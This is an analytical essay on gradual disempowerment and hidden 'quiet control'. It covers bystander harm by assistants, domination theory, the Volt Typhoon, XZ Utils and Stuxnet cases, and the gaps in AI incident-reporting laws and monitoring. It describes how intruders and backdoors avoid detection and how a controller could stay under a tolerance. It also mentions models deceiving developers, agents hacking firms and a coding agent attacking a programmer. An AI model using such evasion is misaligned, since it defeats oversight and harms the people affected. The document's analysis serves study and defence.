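Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. Anyone who uses royal history as a model for gradual disempowerment should therefore expect a lot of open conflict, as Jedlička does.

The argument from truthful assistants assumes that people would want the truth. The critic's post considers the opposite case, in which customers prefer AIs that flatter them, companies sell those AIs, and the companies end up deluding themselves about it. The critic found this case more convincing than expected but still doubted it, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other topics.

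An assistant that serves its user well can also take power from somebody else. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likens having a corrigible AI, one that acts as a part of its user and accepts correction, to gaining prosthetic legs, which sounds good for the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) looks at bystanders in computer-generated settings. When the assistant could intervene directly and pursued what it inferred to be the user's goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the settings. When it tried to increase the user's power to act, it disempowered the bystander in 27%. We can't infer much from artificial settings about how often this would happen in a real workplace, but the results show that an AI can be aligned with its user and bad for someone else. If only supplier A can afford a good AI to write its bids, supplier B loses contracts even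 though the AI has done exactly what it should.

### Who loses if everyone gets richer?

Suppose gradual disempowerment happens in its comfortable form, where people are four times as rich and agreed to every step because each one improved their lives. It seems odd to call this a catastrophe. Even Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment in culture "is not obviously bad in and of itself".

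People whose lives improve may still be harmed, most simply because somebody may be taking part of the gains they would otherwise have received. Imagine that the purchasing office's AI saves so much money that the office can award 1,100 contracts a week instead of 1,000. B's 49% is now 539 contracts, which is more than the 500 that used to be its fair share but 11 fewer than the 550 that would be fair now. If A arranged the tilt and hid it, B's owners never agreed to it, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they weren't harmed.

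This kind of extraction needs someone in control, or at least someone who takes. Under drift, B may be 11 contracts short although nobody took them. This is still a loss, and perhaps an unfair one, but showing it requires knowing what B would have won otherwise. The office could find out with a holdout, in which officials rank a random sample of bids without the AI. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about a whole civilisation when they call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, but there is no second civilisation to compare it with.

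Losing the ability to change course harms people even when nobody is in control. Suppose a system that people depend on has a 2% chance each year of turning bad for them. Over thirty years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 45%. Until it happens, people who can replace the system look no better off than people who can't, but once it does, those who can't will suffer indefinitely rather than for a while.

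People's consent to each step doesn't settle whether losing control harms them. Vredenburgh notes that a single decision to deploy an AI system may bring a clear benefit and add very little risk, while the whole series of such decisions adds a great deal of risk. Someone could reasonably accept each decision but object to their combined effect. People born later would have had no say in any of them.

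This answer has limits. People often give up options, and an option that nobody would ever want to use is worth nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that aligned AI might also make it easier to change course. The post argues that people can leave most of the work until they understand the problems better, because the problems would emerge slowly. That is sensible only if people notice the problems while they can still do something about them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, since the process might disable the usual means of correction. Still, this is probably the best answer for drift, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm and it explains why more money might not make up for the loss.

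A controller may also do no harm now but keep the power to do it later. Supplier A, having bribed the engineer, could leave the rankings fair until one enormous contract came up, and bias them only then. Until then, the office would be like a homeowner whose key a burglar has copied. This answer applies only if someone holds such power, but drift can give it to someone by accident. A state that pays most of its citizens' income has power over them whether or not anyone planned it.

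Unused leverage is a risk of future harm, and how serious it is depends on how likely the holder is to use it and how much damage that would do. When people know about the leverage, it can do harm even if it is never used, because they start trying to please the holder. This doesn't happen when the control is hidden, because people don't know there is anyone to please.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests that the office is already worse off, even if A never touches the rankings. Pettit belongs to a republican tradition, going back to ancient Rome, in which freedom means having no master. He told the online magazine Persuasion that, for the Romans, having a boss made a person unfree. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) treats the slave as the extreme case of unfreedom, however much the master lets the slave do.

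*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's definition of domination to AI. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A quiet controller fits this definition well. Supplier A can interfere in the office's choice of supplier whenever it likes, and with impunity as long as it stays hidden, even if it leaves its own share at 50%.

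It is less clear whether an AI can be a master. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions, though Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm might transmit the will of its creators. An AI with a hidden objective may have enough of a will to be a master, unlike a ranking model that merely favours long words.

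Drift raises a harder problem, because there may be no master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, hold that only agents can dominate, whether individuals or organised groups. Other philosophers think social structures can too. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that market forces dominate people, because producers must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. The encyclopedia also mentions warehouse workers whose hours and jobs depend on algorithms they can't contest. If these philosophers are right, a company that must automate or fail is already dominated, even though nobody is steering. Pettit's side replies that structures only help agents to dominate.

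We can apply the idea to much of *Gradual Disempowerment* without settling this dispute. A state can be an agent in Pettit's sense, because an organised group can have shared aims and act on them. If a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour, and its police can prevent any protest, it has unchecked power over them. That is domination even if the state treats them well and nobody planned for it to gain such power. But a slow change in tastes caused by millions of AI-written videos wouldn't be domination in Pettit's sense, because no one can interfere at will.

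The usual objection is that this account condemns too much, since it implies that a strong person dominates a weak one he could beat up, and that a loving parent dominates a child she could mistreat. Marilyn Friedman suggests counting only actual or attempted interference, in which case a controller that never interferes dominates nobody. Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that republicans give to non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do. Defenders can answer that power no longer dominates once its misuse carries a real penalty, as it does under laws against assault and child abuse. This answer works fairly well for AI, since a supplier who could bias a model but would probably face prison within a month of doing so does not dominate anyone.

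Republican philosophers such as Pettit and Lovett would not accept good character as a substitute for such a check, because they deny that the powerful can reduce domination by restraining themselves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By contrast, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are selfish and often incompetent. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard, which limits the alcoholic's choices without wronging him. Handing decisions to a competent AI could be similar, provided people can take back control when they ask for it.

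## What do documented cases outside AI show?

Hackers and criminals have held hidden control over working systems for years, and investigators have described some cases in detail. The four below come from public utilities, free software, a uranium plant and the poor outskirts of São Paulo. In the first two, intruders kept the systems running while they prepared for something else. At the uranium plant, saboteurs only made operations look normal. São Paulo is the only case where keeping order may have been part of how an unauthorised party ruled.

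### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI announced that the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the agencies judge with high confidence that the hackers wanted to reach the systems that run physical equipment, so that they could disrupt them in a crisis or war. The hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

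In the meantime, the intruders had good reason to leave everything running. A water company whose pumps fail will search its network and may find the intruder, and the ability to stop those pumps is far more useful at the start of a war than in peacetime.

In *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure Posed by Cyberattacks*, Joyce (2024), a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, explained to a congressional subcommittee why the usual alarms did not go off. Joyce said that the hackers generally logged in as legitimate users whose identities they had stolen. They brought no custom malware, so antivirus programs had nothing to recognise. Companies also watch for large amounts of data leaving their networks, but these hackers hadn't come to steal data. According to CISA, they may even have avoided using some stolen passwords outside office hours. Once inside, they did little except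 look around and make sure they could get back in.

Joyce credits their discovery to foreign intelligence combined with data from internet and security companies, neither of which a typical victim would have had. The small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of its intruders from an FBI phone call in November 2023. The caller said the utility was one of about 200 victims and asked its manager to click on a link, which sounded like a scam, according to the American Public Power Association. The hackers had been inside for more than 300 days, according to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article. They hadn't reached the control systems, because the utility kept those on a separate part of its network.

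Officials disagree somewhat about how well the campaign went. At a conference in 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said the hackers had "really failed" to persist quietly in American networks. The Record reports her reasoning in *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. She said the agencies worked out the group's methods and taught companies to hunt for them. Some infrastructure owners then found the hackers in their own systems.

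*Silent Train* (2026), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes how Volt Typhoon routes its attacks through constantly changing chains of hacked routers and other devices. The lab's researchers first saw this activity consistently in November 2023, and it increased after the US government disrupted the group's older network. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the hackers could build a new chain in under two minutes and that the researchers had notified hundreds of victims. The lead researcher warned against treating the findings as "a complete census".

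Governments still regard the threat as current. In April 2026 British, American and other agencies warned of a general shift among Chinese hackers towards using covert networks of compromised devices. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) gives Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning on critical infrastructure as an example. Walter may well be right about the networks that defenders searched, but nobody can say whether the claim holds for those they didn't search.

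The hackers' purpose is also somewhat uncertain, since they have not carried out the attack they seem to be preparing. The agencies infer it from which organisations the hackers chose and how little they did there. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, note that Microsoft had only medium confidence in a similar conclusion in May 2023. They also date the campaign from mid-2021, whereas five years of access by February 2024 would mean it began in early 2019 or before. The inference about purpose seems sound, but it predicts an attack only if there is a major crisis, so years of peace do little to test it.

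### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack on XZ Utils in a 2024 timeline. In October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. The following year, other unfamiliar accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin began to share the work, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new releases.

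Anyone who judged the project by its output would have seen it improve, because an overworked volunteer now had competent help. Jia Tan's conduct fits Christiano's argument that an influence-seeker would do its job well. By doing good work, Jia Tan earned the right to publish software that a great many computers would install.

In February 2024 Jia Tan used that right to publish a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines.

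Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later. While running speed tests on a database, he noticed that failed SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered an odd error message from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March 2024.

The xz Utils backdoor delayed logins by half a second, which wouldn't breach any ordinary uptime target. Freund noticed the delay because he was running tests that required an unusually quiet machine, and a tidier backdoor might have caused no noticeable delay. By then, the backdoored version had reached mainly test releases of Linux, and nobody has shown that Jia Tan ever used the backdoor. Jia Tan had gained trust over more than two years, then lost it within weeks of abusing it. Nobody has publicly established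 who Jia Tan was.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, analysed two versions of the Stuxnet attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later version periodically changed the speed of the rotors. In both cases the operators' screens showed the plant running normally.

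Langner thinks the attackers behind Stuxnet could have destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out instead. The centrifuges were poorly designed and often broke anyway. As long as the failures looked like the usual breakdowns, engineers would look for bad parts and keep installing new machines for the worm to damage.

Researchers at the security company Symantec later found that an early version of the worm was in circulation by November 2007, so the operation lasted at least two and a half years. A small Belarusian antivirus firm discovered the worm in June 2010 while examining a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. It had spread well beyond the machines that controlled the centrifuges, to ordinary computers like these.

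Stuxnet doesn't meet the definition of quiet control, because the plant did not keep performing well. In 2010 David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges over a few months, and thought Stuxnet might be the reason. Anyone who counted the broken machines could see that something was wrong. The operators could not rely on their screens, because the attackers controlled the system that supplied the readings. Engineers have since developed ways to detect replayed readings by adding signals to a system.

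The purchasing office could have a similar problem if it relied on the ranking model's own reports to check whether its awards were fair.

### São Paulo

A handful of prisoners founded the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a Brazilian gang, in 1993. It came to control more than 135 prisons in the state of São Paulo and extended its power to the poor outskirts of the cities, where it banned killings it hadn't authorised. During the 2000s the state's homicide rate fell by about three quarters.

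A drug gang has much to gain from peace, because murders attract police and frighten customers, and settling disputes gives the gang authority over the people who bring them. Olson's stationary bandit kept order for similar reasons. Meanwhile, the government was remarkably successful by the most prominent measure of public safety.

The PCC's rule was never much of a secret to the people living under it. State officials played down the gang's existence in the 1990s, but could no longer do so after February 2001, when prisoners rebelled in 29 prisons on the same day. In May 2006 the gang attacked police across the state and brought much of the city of São Paulo to a halt. Neither exposure ended the gang's rule. Ending it would have required the state to govern places that the gang already governed.

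It is harder to establish that the gang caused the fall in homicides. In *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, Biderman, De Lima and colleagues (2014) compared favelas, or informal settlements, that the PCC took over at different times. In an invented example, murders fall from 10 to 6 a year in a favela that the gang enters, and from 10 to 8 in a similar one that it hasn't reached. The second favela suggests that murders would have fallen by two anyway, so the gang's estimated effect is a further fall of two.

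Biderman and colleagues found that the gang's dominance reduced violent crime and had no effect on property crime. The property crime finding slightly supports their claim that the gang caused the fall in violence, because better policing or a stronger economy might have reduced theft as well, while a ban on killing wouldn't necessarily do so. The finding doesn't rule out other causes that act mainly on violence, such as fewer guns.

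The design also depends on the favelas being comparable. The PCC didn't choose them at random, and if it tended to enter places where violence was already about to fall, the estimate would overstate the PCC's effect. A gang that forbids murder may also get better at hiding bodies, so recorded killings could fall more than actual killings.

Even a large effect in the favelas might explain only a small part of the statewide decline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the state's murders happened in favelas that the PCC took over, and that its arrival halved those murders. The state's total would fall by 10%. That would leave most of a 75% decline unexplained, unless the gang's ban also prevented killings elsewhere.

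Other changes may also have contributed to the fall in homicides. Brazil tightened its gun laws in 2003, and São Paulo imprisoned many more people and reformed its police. Some of the same economists have studied rival explanations. In 2010 Biderman, João de Mello and Alexandre Schneider estimated that laws restricting night-time alcohol sales cut homicides by about 10% in those towns around the city of São Paulo that adopted them. De Mello and Schneider also linked much of the state's fall in homicides to a shrinking share of young men in the population.

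Other economists compared whole municipalities and found no statistical evidence that the PCC played a relevant role in the decline in violence. They measured its strength by the number of attacks it carried out in May 2006. That measure is awkward because a gang that rules by keeping the peace might have little need to attack anyone where its hold was strongest. The favela study is reasonable evidence that the gang reduced violence in places it took over, but the evidence that it caused most of the statewide decline is much weaker.

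### How long do intruders stay hidden?

In computer security, dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the global median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It attributes the increase to intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring.

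The two-week median is much shorter than the 300 days at Littleton, let alone five years, partly because it combines different kinds of intruder. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, so its dwell time is short by design, while spies want to stay hidden indefinitely.

The figure also leaves out every undiscovered intrusion. Suppose 100 break-ins happen in a year. In 80, the intruder is noisy and the victim notices after ten days. In the other 20, the intruder is quiet and has a 10% chance of discovery each year. By the end of the first year, investigators know of all 80 noisy cases and about two quiet ones. Among these known cases, the median dwell time is ten days, and quiet intruders seem to make up about 2% of break-ins instead of the true 20%. The two quiet cases will have lasted less than a year, although a typical quiet intruder would stay for many years.

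Nobody knows the real proportions, but some cases could certainly have gone undiscovered. Dragos, in *Launched: 9th Annual Dragos OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), reports that only 46% of its assessments found adequate monitoring of industrial networks. In 56% of its penetration tests, the testers misused tools already on the victim's system without setting off an alert. Dragos also found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should prompt a security investigation. Dragos sells industrial security, and its clients aren't a random sample, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

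Victims can also be unaware of an intruder that the authorities have been watching for years. In August 2026 American officials seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, another Chinese state-sponsored group, which had been active for more than eight years. The summary at the top of Kapko's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (2026) describes the group's intrusions as undetected for all that time, but the article adds that the FBI had been investigating the group since at least 2019.

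We can't tell from the four cases how common quiet control is, because we know about them only through their exposure. We also can't conclude that routine monitoring seldom works, even though secret intelligence exposed Volt Typhoon, a speed test exposed the XZ backdoor and a faulty computer exposed Stuxnet. Intruders whom routine monitoring catches in the first week don't become famous cases of long-hidden control.

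## Why do incident reports and disruption metrics miss it?

Before an AI incident reaches an official record, someone has to notice a harm, attribute it to an AI system, and find that it fits a definition of an incident and crosses a threshold. The tilt in the purchasing office could go unrecorded at any of these steps.

Supplier B wins 490 contracts in a week and has no reason to think it should have won 500. If its owners become suspicious, they have to show that the AI was to blame, which is hard when every contest was close. Even with proof, they would struggle to find a definition of an incident that covers a supplier winning slightly too few contracts. The ten lost contracts are worth about $500,000 a week, which matters a lot to B but is far below the thresholds in American laws on frontier AI.

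*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts the requirements for a report into three layers. Data determine what anyone can detect, definitions determine what counts as an incident, and triggers determine when somebody has to act. Gaps in the data or the definitions carry through to the triggers. Even if a legislature lowered its damage threshold to one dollar, B's owners wouldn't know they had anything to report.

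The data are also split among people who can't do much with their own part. The firm that built the ranking model can inspect its training data but doesn't see who loses contracts. The office sees the awards, and B sees only its own bids. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for a similar problem: the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost only to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. If a bribed engineer arranged the tilt, that engineer is also the person best placed to report it.

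### What the law counts as an incident

The table compares three laws with the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in 2024.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
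| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Almost the same as in California | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
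| OECD definition | Nobody | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | Not a law |

The EU's definition is the widest of the three legal ones. The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, set no minimum size for a breach of a fundamental-rights obligation, so a hiring system with a slight bias against women could qualify. The article also defines a "widespread infringement" as unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of individuals in several member states. That conduct can be ongoing, so this is the closest the Act comes to a rule for ongoing conditions. But someone has to establish that the conduct is unlawful, which is hard when each decision looks acceptable on its own.

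The infrastructure category fits quiet control much worse. An AI that stayed in a water company's network for years while the pumps ran, as Volt Typhoon did, would have disrupted nothing.

The reporting duty in the European Commission's *Article 73* covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and law enforcement but not public purchasing, so the office's ranking model probably wouldn't be covered. Even for high-risk systems, operators of critical infrastructure would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under their own sector's rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

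For now the duty covers almost no systems. Most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030 to comply. A separate duty already binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

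California's law is narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main threshold is "a single incident" that kills or badly injures over 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. A $50,000 contract is one twenty-thousandth of that sum. A thousand offices using the same tilted model would pass $1 billion, but only through 520,000 separate awards a year. A lawyer might argue that these awards all arose from one incident, since the statute doesn't define the word, but would also have to show that contracts B never won were B's property.

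The statute also covers tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues add property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections and isn't part of the reporting duty. So if an engineer altered the model's weights to win contracts for A, that would not be a reportable incident.

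One category in the statute requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This is closer to quiet control than anything else in these laws, and it might well apply to a model with a hidden objective. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The category doesn't cover a human who deceives the developer, or drift, which involves no deception.

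New York's definitions, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are nearly word for word the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a lower threshold for when the reporting period begins, which is once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Outsiders will learn little from the reports in either state, because both states exempt them from public records laws and plan yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

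The OECD's wording is the most promising, because a tilt could be a "circumstance" even if it isn't an event. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), aims to align the EU's monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible. But guidance can't change the Act, which requires an "incident or malfunctioning".

Every deadline in these laws starts when somebody finds out. That is unavoidable, since nobody can report what they don't know, but it means that quiet control never triggers a deadline if it stays hidden. Enforcement has so far followed visible events too. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the EU could open investigations of the two companies as early as December 2026, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Even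 with incidents this conspicuous, Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts questioning how far the EU's powers reach.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they should. They built a set of criteria from AI laws and from the practice of older fields such as public health and finance, then applied it to ten documented cases. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

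1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses?
3. Is it one of a few things that need immediate escalation, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of developer control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count as one?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
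7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a fault in other systems or countries?

The assessor then escalates the incident, which means calling for international coordination, issues an alert, or discards it.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation. They were a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of non-consensual sexual images from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to an alert: an exposed database at a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was a case of military targeting, which existing rules excluded. The third was OpenAI's alleged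 failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. It was discarded because the AI hadn't caused the shooting.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. The images and the psychological harm qualified only because the fourth criterion let the assessors add up many small harms. Even this result is a little uncertain. The severity test requires level 4 on a five-level scale. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed it once grouped, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they used the scale's quantified descriptions. The escalation seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement that the harm was obviously serious.

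The test also reveals little about whether incidents get noticed, because somebody had already noticed all ten. The closest to quiet control is the Pravda network, one of the Russian operations, which used more than 280 websites to plant pro-Kremlin disinformation where it would enter the training data of AI models. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. The chatbots kept working as usual. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian activity, and that AI developers would not have found the pattern even if they had pooled all their data. Victims of Volt Typhoon also mostly had to learn about their intruders from outsiders.

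The purchasing office's bias would probably fail the first criterion, because nobody could show that AI caused any particular award. It could still qualify under the fourth, but only if someone already suspected that the awards had a common cause.

Gomez and colleagues considered making the intention behind an incident a criterion but decided against it, because assessors can rarely establish intention early on. International health rules also apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate, which is sensible because a disease needs containing either way. But for quiet control, criteria that ignore intention leave out the central fact that somebody is steering.

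### Rules for events applied to standing conditions

Gomez and colleagues blame undetected incidents on four features of current rules. One is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, even where waiting is dangerous. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Another is that current rules assess incidents one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour at its peak, and hardly any of them would count as severe alone. EU financial firms already have to add together computer incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule would help with the tilt once someone had identified the cause.

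Thresholds can also be hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether its system has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's casualty and damage thresholds are clear, but a wide range of harm falls below them. For example, a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall short of both.

Incident reports miss quiet control mainly because they apply rules for discrete events to standing conditions. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. We can't infer from this how many of them ChatGPT has harmed, since many people have such problems anyway. But suppose it harmed them all. The harm would have no starting date and no end, and would be spread over most of the world. A rule that required a report whenever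 more than 1,000 people were affected would produce one every week, and regulators would soon stop reading them, while a threshold of a million people would never produce one. Nobody could tell from either version whether the problem was getting worse.

The purchasing office has the same difficulty on a small scale. It would file 52 nearly identical reports a year if it had to report every week with an unfair award, and none if it had to report only weeks with at least 100 unfair awards.

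### Why disruption metrics read normal

Financial regulators have more experience with thresholds than AI regulators do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for computer incidents at financial firms. The Bank of England requires firms to set impact tolerances, the points at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Suppose the purchasing office borrowed both ideas. The DORA figures below come from Gomez and colleagues, and the limit on late contracts is invented.

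| Measure | Level that raises the alarm | Reading at the purchasing office |
|---|---|---|
| Clients affected (DORA) | More than 10% of clients, or 100,000 | None, as both suppliers can bid as usual |
| Duration (DORA) | More than 24 hours | No interruption |
| Geographical spread (DORA) | Two or more EU countries | None |
| Financial impact (DORA) | More than €100,000 | No loss to the office, which pays normal prices |
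| Late contracts (impact tolerance) | More than 50 in a week | None |

The readings would be the same whether A won 50%, 51% or 60% of the contracts, as long as the contracts went out on time.

DORA's rules cover corrupted data and malicious access to important systems as well as downtime, so a bank that learned of a poisoned model might well have to report it. The office's table would then show a tilt that had lasted far longer than 24 hours and affected one supplier out of two. The thresholds work reasonably well for sorting incidents by size after someone has found them.

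Adding more metrics like uptime, error rates and recovery times won't help much. They all measure how well the service does what its managers asked for, and a service under quiet control still does that.

### Tolerances on the rate of a harm

Gomez and colleagues also propose borrowing from finance the way banks handle fraud. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, so they compare their losses with a baseline and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance, rather than reporting each stolen card as an emergency. Regulators could treat standing conditions similarly, acting when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally.

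Before anyone can set a sensible baseline and tolerance for these harms, companies have to agree on how to categorize them and then measure them continuously. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on psychological effects cover overlapping but different things, and companies today publish only occasional snapshots. No AI framework works this way yet, and Gomez and colleagues think there are still too few recorded incidents for reliable baselines.

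The purchasing office could detect a tilt towards A by having officials rank the bids for a random 100 of the 1,000 contracts each week without the AI. If A wins 50% of those contracts over a long period and 51% of the rest, the AI is favouring A. The gap would exceed a tolerance of half a percentage point and trigger an inquiry. Comparing this year's awards with last year's would not reveal the tilt if it was already there last year, because it would be part of the baseline.

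Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how much people use a system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count of incidents depends on how often AI does harm, how widely people use it and how readily they report the harm. If reports double while use triples, reports per use fall by a third. They propose asking questions that specify a group at risk, an exposure, a countable harm and a period, then estimating harm and exposure separately. For the office, the question might be how many of the close contests the AI ranks in a year go to the wrong supplier.

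A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how rough the available counts are. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Chatbots can't have become thousands of times more dangerous in a year. The jump evidently comes from a few entries that cover very many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that databases built on news favour acute, dramatic events over chronic and diffuse ones, which makes them poorly suited to detecting a subtle bias.

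Measuring harm per use can also make a growing total harm look like an improvement. Mengesha and colleagues call a harm "mitigating", one of their four types of trend, if exposure grows while harm per use falls or stays level. Suppose the tilted model spreads from one office to 1,000 and moves 1% of contracts in each. B's losses grow a thousandfold, but their simple grid would class the trend as mitigating because the harm per contract hasn't changed. Their fuller method, which allows for uncertainty, would leave it unclassified. A regulator would need to watch the total harm as well as the rate.

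Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adjust for reporting delays and media attention as well as use. For self-driving cars, they could use the miles driven in California, which companies have to report. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of software projects on GitHub, a much weaker measure. They conclude that statistical models alone can't determine the risk and that experts have to make the final judgement.

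Abraham and colleagues also divide the life of a harm into phases. They call the earliest phase "no evidenced occurrence" and warn against taking it as proof that no harm exists. The Institute for Security and Technology is less careful, describing its lowest warning level for loss of control as normal operation with no observed indicators. An undiscovered tilt would be placed in the earliest phase and at the lowest warning level. It might actually belong in the phase Abraham and colleagues call "endemic and unmitigated", in which a harm has become routine and nothing has reduced it.

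Even with better statistics, someone still has to suspect the right thing. Banks can tolerate some fraud because customers complain when money disappears from their accounts, and because banks know what fraud looks like. The office would set up a holdout to compare A's share only if someone already suspected that the model might favour A. If the model instead favoured bids that used a certain software product, whoever supplied it, A's share could stay at 50% and the office wouldn't measure the harm.

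A controller who knows the tolerance can also stay just below it. With a limit of half a percentage point, supplier A could take four extra contracts a week without triggering an inquiry. But it used to take ten, so B would get six back even if nobody discovered the bribe.

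## Why does testing before release miss it, and what can audits find?

The purchasing office could have had the ranking model tested before buying it. Red-teamers would probably have passed it.

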